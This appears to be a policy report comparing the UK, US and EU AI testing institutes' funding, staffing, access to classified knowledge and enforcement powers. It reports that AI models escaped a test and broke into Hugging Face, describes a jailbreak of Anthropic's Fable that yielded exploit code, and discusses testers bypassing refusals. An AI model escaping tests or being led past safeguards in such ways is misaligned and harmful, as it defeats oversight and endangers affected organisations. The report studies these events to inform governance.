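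A University of Cambridge study published in July, reported in the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and engineering weapons, including explosive devices. Conventional explosives are not among CAISSI's three examples or the EU Code's four named risks, though the UK AISI's work on crime might cover them. The report doesn't establish how much the models helped, so it is only weak evidence of uplift, but it gives testers a good reason to measure it.

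Neither discovery came from a sector regulator, but regulators might do better with dangers that appear only when many systems interact. The UK AISI's agenda mentions markets becoming unstable because many AI agents trade with one another. Testing one model at a time would probably not reveal this, but a financial regulator already receives the trade records. Its staff could notice a problem within hours, although they might need the institute's help to trace it to a behavior shared by several firms' models.

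## Staff, money and secret knowledge

Tracing unusual trades to a model's behaviour requires staff who understand how models work, and the three institutes differ greatly in how many such staff they can afford.

### Budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the richest of the institutes. It puts its funding at £66 million a year, about $88 million, and has priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the chancellor promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), without saying over how many years. This would raise its annual budget to £106 million if spread over three years, or £90 million if spread over five.

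CAISI's budget is given as either $10 million or $15 million a year, depending on whether a loan is counted. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which adds $5 million a year. The loan explains why Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the UK AISI almost six times as much. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so the loan has presumably run out and $10 million is the better figure today.

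A budget of $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computers, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. The institute suggests setting aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or roughly $680,000 on this budget. Ruling out a 2% success rate on a cyber range like Zero Energy costs about $64,000, so the centre could do that ten times a year. But it has agreements with five companies and must also test biology and chemistry. The money would buy more testing if developers gave the centre free access.

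The think tank estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do all the work the president's AI plan assigns it. That figure may be low, because it assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates. But two models had already solved the Zero Energy test by the time the UK AISI published its results.

*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (Transformer, 2025) puts the office's funding at €46.5 million. It compares this with the £100 million the UK AISI began with, so the figure is probably a starting sum, not an annual budget. The money also has to cover all the office's work, most of which isn't testing.

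Older regulators are much larger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil reactors, has had a budget of more than $900 million and nearly 3,000 staff in recent years, and recovers most of the money in fees from the companies it oversees. It keeps inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, which is expensive, so the institutes wouldn't need as large a budget. Still, its budget is about ninety times CAISI's, and it oversees an industry whose technology changes far more slowly.

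### Headcounts

In August 2025 the UK AISI had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, and it now reports more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If the institute still had around 250, the American centre had about 80 at most, and some of those may have been junior or on loan from other agencies.

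The difference in budgets seems to affect results. Transformer reviewed what OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 and what Anthropic published about Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute and none to the American one. This is weak evidence, since CAISI could have reported its findings privately.

The European Commission planned for its AI Office to start work in June 2024 with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Nearly a year later it had 100 (Euronews, 2025). It had reached 145 by July 2026, when a Commission official told Soares (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026) that 38 people worked in the AI safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, and 34 in regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday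 with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the safety unit's size as 36. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament that the unit had "over 40" staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Dagens PS, a Swedish business newspaper, reports that the work on the most capable models will probably need more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units, which now have 72 between them. Round numbers like these are hard to check, but the safety unit does seem understaffed. If it concentrated on eight developers, it would have fewer than five people for each, and they would have to cover weapons, cyber-attacks, manipulation and loss of control. Ofcom, an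 ordinary communications regulator, has 50 people in data science and machine learning. Most of them presumably couldn't test a frontier model for weapons knowledge, but a government that can pay for 50 specialists at a communications regulator can also pay for 50 at an AI safety institute.

Developers' safety teams are harder to count. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. This is only a columnist's guess, but if it is roughly right, the UK AISI's technical staff is not much smaller than a large developer's safety team. The developer's team has better access, though, and can ask the people who trained the model why it did something strange.

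### Pay

A UK AISI job advertisement, preserved on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offers up to £145,000. The base salary is £68,770, and the rest is a "technical talent allowance". AISI says employees can spend the allowance however they like, so it effectively lets AISI pay well above the normal civil service rate.

At the exchange rate used above, £145,000 is about $193,000. The Institute for Progress bases its American estimates on $195,200, the top of the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and the centre can pay senior scientists more. So the best-paid ordinary specialists in the two countries could earn almost the same. The two institutes differ in how many such people each can employ.

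The EU AI Office pays less. In 2025 it advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, though EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and no government will match that. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning spells of public service between better-paid jobs.

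| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million ($88 million), before the new money | $10 million | Unclear |
| All staff | About 250 (August 2025) | Perhaps 80 at most (July 2026) | 145 (July 2026) |
| Specialists | Over 100 technical staff | Unclear | 38 in the safety unit |
| Top ordinary pay for specialists | About $193,000 | About $195,000 | About $120,000 (2025) |

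Some people do choose the lower salary. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist who joined the institute instead of a technology company in San Francisco and leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

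Brussels recruits from a much smaller pool. Commission staff normally have to be EU citizens, and officials feel pressure to balance 27 nationalities. The law allows exceptions, but they can provoke political opposition. Euronews cites Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist who withdrew from a senior Commission post after President Macron and others objected to her nationality. Hiring takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs in the meantime. At least two of the office's employees moved to the UK AISI in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz, one of the office's better-known recruits, had come from there.

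### Leadership and turnover

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reported that the White House's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Department of Energy during President Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason (Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became CAISI's acting director. In early November the centre still had no permanent head, and three senior officials were due to leave for the White House.

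Britain has had nearly as many changes. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved to a more senior government job in 2025. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, led the institute for about a year and then returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a government AI adviser who had helped set up the institute, would replace Beaumont. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.

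The British departures probably did less harm, because each person stayed in or near government and each new director already knew the work. Burns's removal was also discouraging to other candidates, because most people who have built frontier models did so at a handful of companies, and they now know that the White House may hold a former employer against them.

The EU AI Office's problem has been empty posts. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, is an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in September 2025. The office has since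 filled it.

An institute that relies on voluntary agreements can lose more when an employee leaves than a regulator that has legal powers, because much of its usefulness depends on what its employees know. This includes which settings bring out a model's full ability, whom to call at a company for a version without safeguards, and which strange result last spring came from a badly configured router.

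Short stays also leave posts vacant. If people stay for *s* months on average and each replacement takes *r* months to arrive, the average share of posts vacant is *r* ÷ (*s* + *r*). In a team of 40 whose members stay two years and take six months to replace, an average of eight posts are vacant (6 ÷ 30 = 20%). If people stay for only one year, the average is about 13. New staff then need time to learn the tests.

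Some turnover is useful, however. Someone who left a developer three years ago knows how companies trained models then, and tours of duty bring in people with newer knowledge. These tours work best when a few people stay long enough to teach each new group what the last one learned. CAISI may still have such people, since Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety in July.

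### Why some tests need secrets

Suppose a tester asks a model how to design part of a nuclear weapon and gets a confident, detailed answer. Someone who has read everything public on the subject can check the answer against those sources, but they leave out important details, and some are wrong. Only someone who knows how real weapons work can judge whether the answer would help or mislead a builder.

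The test questions may need protection too. Asking about a specific step in a process reveals that the step matters, and people without security clearance could read any question sent to a developer's servers. Testers with secret questions therefore need a copy of the model on a secure government system, or an equally secure arrangement with the developer. Afterwards, they may be able to tell the developer only that its model can reveal too much about a certain subject, so its engineers would have to fix the problem without knowing the details.

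Nuclear weapons are the extreme case because, on a strict reading of American law, information about their design is secret even if someone works it out independently. A company that tested its own model thoroughly could therefore end up with state secrets on its servers.

Secrets matter less in biology. Most of the relevant science is public, and outside experts at SecureBio wrote a good virology test without classified questions. Governments can add knowledge of what old weapons programmes found difficult, and intelligence on who is trying to make biological weapons now. Cyber is in between. Agencies such as GCHQ know of software flaws and attack methods that aren't public, but testers don't need those secrets to see on a cyber range that a model has broken in.

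### Where each institute gets them

The UK AISI gets much of its secret knowledge through people. It has recruited from the intelligence agencies and has national security specialists on its advisory board. Its director until August came from GCHQ. It can also draw on its partners, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the NCSC.

This clashes with its openness to foreign recruits. Standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A recruit from California may therefore know how to get the best out of a model but not be allowed to see the test questions. It would be sensible to pair such recruits with cleared weapons specialists, but each test would then need two people with scarce skills.

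CAISI's remit is unclassified evaluations, so for anything secret it depends on the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and on the intelligence agencies. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists all of these as CAISI's partners. The Institute for Progress also expects CAISI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with departments that have the expertise. Together, these departments probably know more about weapons than any other potential partner of an AI institute. But they have their own priorities, and a small centre with an acting director is badly placed to compete for their specialists' time.

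They can also work with developers directly, without CAISI. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains America's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified setting. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had also developed a classifier, a filter that automatically separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. The agency supplied warning signs that it was willing to share, and Anthropic used them to build the classifier, which correctly sorted 96% of the artificial conversations it was tested on.

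That percentage is a poor guide to ordinary use, where hardly anyone asks about weapons. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is worrying, a filter that wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. But the two sides divided the work impressively. The agency kept its secrets, while Anthropic retained control of its model and learned what to look for without having to learn how a bomb works.

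This is a good argument against the view that only a dedicated AI institute can find dangerous capabilities, because an old specialist body supplied the missing knowledge and the developer supplied the AI skills. That arrangement would be harder to repeat in biology, where no single agency has the key knowledge. The filter also doesn't help with an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

The EU AI Office has the weakest position on secret knowledge. National security remains the responsibility of EU member states, so the Commission has no intelligence service of its own. The EU's Code of Practice names nuclear risks, but France is the only member state with nuclear weapons, and the Commission's nuclear inspectors check civil nuclear material and don't design warheads. Contractors such as FAR.AI and SecureBio can provide good unclassified expertise, and the Commission, which can choose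 outside evaluators, could try to appoint security-cleared experts from national governments. It is unclear how much secret help, if any, member states give it now.

### What money would fix

More money would help CAISSI most. It already pays competitively by government standards and has a reputation for strong technical staff, but it has too few of them and cannot afford serious studies. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about a fifth of the centre's annual budget. At the same price per person, the 860-person trial needed to detect a doubling would cost roughly $10.7 million, more than the centre's entire annual budget. The UK AISI could pay for it with about an eighth of its budget.

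The European Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The office will have the same problems recruiting for these posts as for the old ones unless its rules let it pay more, hire faster and accept more foreigners. Jimmy Farrell, a policy specialist at Pour Demain, similarly told tportal that secure contracts and a different administrative approach are needed as well as funds.

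A legal power to test models also depends on having enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an American proposal that would require the centre to test models before release, but would let the developer go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If the centre had too few testers to finish on time, companies could wait for the deadline to pass and then release their models.

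A larger budget could not have kept Burns in his job, and it can't give a newcomer to London ten years of British residence. It also would not give the EU AI Office access to classified weapons knowledge. A government that has that knowledge would have to agree to share it, and the main obstacle is a lack of trust.

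## What happens after an institute finds a dangerous capability

None of the three institutes can change a developer's model. Only the developer can retrain a closed model, add a filter or switch it off. After a worrying result, an institute has to persuade the developer to act, or persuade someone who can order it to.

### Who hears about a finding

No British or American statute specifies whom the institutes must tell about a dangerous capability. The UK AISI reports to the developers whose models it tests and to ministers and officials, and it publishes many of its results. CAISI has similar contacts, but Transformer notes that Congress has never written CAISI's responsibilities into law, and nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

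According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, EU law requires the AI Office to inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, of any formal measure the Office takes against a developer of general-purpose models.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it must tell | Nobody, by statute | Nobody, by statute | The AI Board, about formal measures; the developer, before a fine |
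| Whom it may tell | Developers, ministers, the NCSC, allied governments, the public | Developers and other agencies; few public reports since June 2026 | Developers, member states, its scientific panel |
| Who can order a change | Nobody, under any law written for AI models | The Commerce Department, which has used export controls | The European Commission, with fines |

British ministers can ask a developer to hold back a model, but a developer that refused would be breaking no law on frontier models.

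### Flaws that developers fix

The most direct response is for the tester to report the problem to the developer's engineers, which requires no legal powers if the developer cooperates. Suppose a tester finds a way of wording questions about a pathogen that gets round a model's refusals. She sends the wording to the developer, whose engineers train a filter to catch it, and then she tries again.

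The British institute seems to do this regularly. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit the institute with finding flaws. Developers normally publish these documents when they release a model, so the institute must have reported the flaws before then. This is good evidence that the companies listened, but weaker evidence that they fixed everything, because each company decides which flaws to list and how to describe them.

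A gap in a safeguard is also easier to deal with than a dangerous ability. When the UK AISI found that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, there was no bug to fix. What mattered was who should have the model, and Anthropic had already decided that. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could repair their own software, and that it coordinated this with US security agencies. The institute's published results therefore can't have caused the restriction, although Anthropic may have seen them before publication.

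### British agencies and financial regulators

The NCSC published non-binding advice to companies alongside the Zero Energy results. This is the clearest British case of a finding that led to action elsewhere in government.

Other British work on AI-enabled hacking has less to do with the institute's tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran hackathons in which staff used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which the government then patched. The government's central monitoring service has also helped to cut the time needed to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Faster repairs make early warnings more useful. If an institute learned of a new hacking ability 30 days before attackers could use it, a department that needed 50 days for repairs would still be exposed when the attacks began.

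In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute, the NCSC and the culture and digital department would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Both announcements followed cases in which models had hacked real organisations during tests, so the government was reacting to accidents rather than to a measured capability. Neal Swaelens, who runs a security company, said a reporting duty would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined an incident.

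The effect on financial regulators is harder to judge, because they might well have acted without the institute. The FCA and the Bank of England published their work on frontier models with cyber capabilities in September, five months after the UK AISI published its first Mythos results. The regulators had probably read those results, but Anthropic had announced much the same abilities itself, and businesses around the world were asking for access to Mythos to check their own software.

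Herrera and Nolan report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos, largely because attacks using it could threaten the financial system.

### The June 2026 export controls

The American ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model. It is also the best-documented case of a government acting on a dangerous capability. CAISI, as it was then called, played very little part in the ban.

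Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went to a few trusted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

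Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

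At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to Axios's source, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Shortly after 5 p.m. the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle between people close to the president, including Bessent, several business leaders and the chief of staff. Herrera and Nolan report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came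 out, partly because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos beyond a list the administration had approved.

#### Whether the danger was real

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak exposed no capabilities that other models lacked. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic found that older models, including the freely downloadable Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It tested eight models on writing the exploit code, and all of them could do it, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

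Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but other people could check this claim because most of the models it named were already on sale. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who agreed that the government's response was out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders need to ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that there would have been no ban if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

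The disagreement was about uplift, here meaning how much more an attacker could do with the jailbroken model than with models already available. Testing institutes exist to answer that question. CAISI could probably have given a first answer within days by running the same prompts on other models, but the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

Anthropic later trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had led to the ban. But this is Anthropic's account, and CAISI was no longer publishing its own.

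#### The law behind the order

The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly.

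Export rules fit AI models poorly. They cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border, whereas a closed model stays on American servers and people abroad send it questions (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Fortune, where Herrera and Nolan write, that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". No court tested the letter, because the department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

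According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks itself, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, computing time, and help from its staff. This could considerably improve CAISI's tests, but Anthropic made the offers to "designated government partners", and the White House may choose partners other than CAISI.

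In a letter of 3 August (US Senate, 2026), five senators asked the administration which officials decide that a model is too dangerous, under what law, and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a weakness that a developer can repair, and an ability that creates an unacceptable risk. They were partly worried that customers who fear another sudden ban may switch to Chinese models.

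Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. Because the developers would be scoring their own products, the scores would be more convincing if a government tester checked them.

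An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. The American government has therefore shown that it can stop a closed model within a day or so. Its testing centre did not raise the alarm or decide how to respond.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

Published law sets out the EU AI Office's powers and the procedure for using them. A case can start with the office's own staff or with a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that issues alerts by majority vote. An alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) gives the office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act.

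Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that a developer:

1. comply with its basic duties under the AI Act, such as those on documentation;
2. reduce a systemic risk, if the office's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
3. restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The second power depends on the office having evaluated the model, which it is not publicly known to have done yet. The text sets no such condition for the third. The Commission only has to find the step necessary and appropriate, so it could in principle recall a model based on a British test, though a court would probably expect very good evidence.

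The European Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply with these requests, whether intentionally or through negligence. According to the Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for refusing access. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

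The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers when talks are not enough. If a developer offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. This would often be the best result because the developer knows which changes will work, though the public might learn little about the original danger.

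#### The first cases

The office's first serious cases came from accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) describes more than 700 agents working together on the attack. Anthropic reported similar incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the office asked both companies for information in October, on the advice of the scientific panel.

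On 6 November it sent further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but that these did not give her officials complete information. They had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, a problem that a reporting requirement can't fix.

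The cases also raise the question of whether the AI Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is a bold reading, and a court may have to decide whether it is right.

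Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. Investigations could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

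Four months after gaining its powers, the European office is still gathering information, while the US government took two models off the market in about a day. The European procedure gives a developer a chance to show that officials have misunderstood the danger, which Anthropic tried to do by telephone in an afternoon. But it would be far too slow if a model were already helping someone attack hospitals.

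### The halt in American publication

CAISI used to publish assessments, such as its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to the Hindustan Times, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who told it to stop in June, and some of his colleagues thought he wanted more control over model evaluation. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role, which suggests that at least one developer would rather deal with civilian testers than with the security agencies.

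Despite the halt, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in late July. It found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The White House may have found criticism of a Chinese model easier to approve. But Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that the centre's recent evaluations no longer covered Chinese propaganda and censorship, which President Trump's own AI plan had told it to study. Khanna asked for the reasons by 1 September.

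The objections came from both parties. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, had already asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that its reports helped outside researchers and that its work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

The centre still wasn't publishing its research in November, when AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* revealed that the centre's staff had an informal link to a White House office. Critics of the link feared political interference, and also that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thought the administration was leaving model safety to secret decisions by security officials, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and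 civil rights.

Others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. According to CNA, a White House official had given a similar reason in October for moving three of the centre's senior staff. The official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to where the president's advisers make AI decisions. By that account, Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre about six months earlier.

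The June ban gives some support to this second argument. The centre was then in the same department as the official who signed the order, but still had little say. Its staff might have had a better chance of explaining what the jailbreak could and couldn't do if they had worked near the people who took Jassy's call.

But the centre could gain influence while losing independence. The three transferred staff would answer to two officials, one of whom, Cairncross, helped to stop the reports. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but with so few reports coming out, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone did. The centre's funding allocation was still unchanged in November.

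### What to publish and what to withhold

The White House has a reasonable case for some secrecy. If a report printed the wording of a working jailbreak, attackers could copy it. A detailed account of which laboratory problems a model solves could also help someone with bad intentions decide which model to use and what to ask it.

But most people who need to prepare don't need those details. The UK AISI published how often Mythos Preview took over the institute's simulated company network, but didn't explain each step. A hospital's head of IT could use that result to argue for new equipment, while an attacker learned only that Mythos was worth having. A maker of DNA-screening software needs to know more, such as what kinds of sequences a new model can design, but an institute could tell a few such companies this in confidence.

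How long an institute keeps details secret matters as much as which details it withholds. Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately to its maker and publish it later, often after 90 days. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. An institute could disclose a new hacking ability in the same way. This would work less well in biology, where better vaccines or screening may take years to develop, so some details may need to stay secret indefinitely.

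Keeping test results secret also protects less when the model is open-weight. Anyone with the skill can download Kimi K3 and test it, so a government that withheld its results would mostly be hiding them from people who can't run the tests themselves, including most sector regulators.

The US government currently withholds more information than the danger seems to require. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the administration had not disclosed what its new tests measure. An energy regulator without access to classified results can't tell whether a model has crossed the cyber threshold, or whether the power companies it oversees have weeks or months to prepare. Even Anthropic may have learned little in June. According to Axios's source, officials gave the company 90 minutes to act, citing a national security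 threat but giving no further details.

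## Proposals for closing the gap

Almost everyone who proposed a reform in late 2026 wanted someone outside the developer to test frontier models. They disagreed about who should run the tests and who should be able to stop a release.

### A separate British regulator

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to add a regulator alongside its existing expert institute. In its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*, the committee asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent verification of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold for "unsafe"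 and judges whether its models cross it.

The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards. Two concern access. The government has no statutory power to see models, and controls on training, testing and internal use are weak. Two concern evidence. Nobody independently verifies developers' claims, and no law requires an independently scrutinised safety assessment before a high-risk deployment. Four concern the response. Nobody has defined unacceptable harms or has the power to order a halt, and both the safeguards for irreversible releases and the rules on liability and redress are too weak. The last two are the lack of mandatory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers. Closing these gaps could help officials learn of dangers that nobody tests for. The list does not include a shortage of skilled staff, although the committee notes that the UK AISI's work depends on access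 to talent.

The committee wants the regulator to be separate from the UK AISI so that it is clear who is responsible for what. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. The institute would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting rules. A developer or a member of the public could then find out who set a limit, what evidence it was based on, and how to challenge it.

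Separating testing from enforcement might also protect the institute's working relationships with developers. Their engineers may be more open with a tester who can't punish them, for example about which settings bring out a model's full ability. The EU AI Office does both testing and enforcement, so its experience will eventually provide some evidence on this.

But a finding would have to pass through two bodies before anyone acted on it. If the institute received a model 30 days before release and spent 20 of them testing it, the regulator would have 10 days to read the evidence, hear the developer's reply and decide. The regulator would also need a few evaluators of its own, or it would have to accept all the institute's findings without checking them.

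Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has proposed a much broader body. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules across the whole supply chain. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* adds that the regulator could write codes of practice and impose sanctions. It would deal with unfair automated decisions as well as frontier models, and might receive far more complaints about automated decisions.

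The government has not accepted either plan. In a written answer recorded in Hansard in September 2025, the AI minister told MPs that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a minister defended the government's approach by pointing to the UK AISI's expertise, and doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit what was coming. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since moved somewhat closer to the committees' position. IBTimes UK reports that he wants developers to report incidents and independent experts to assess how well companies manage risks. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. But so far he has asked companies to cooperate and has not announced a law that would require them to.

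### Bills in the US Congress

Three American bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills as they stood in early December.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
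| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Models need approval | Yes, set by the government |
| How a release stops | The government blocks it | The government withholds approval | The commerce secretary blocks it |

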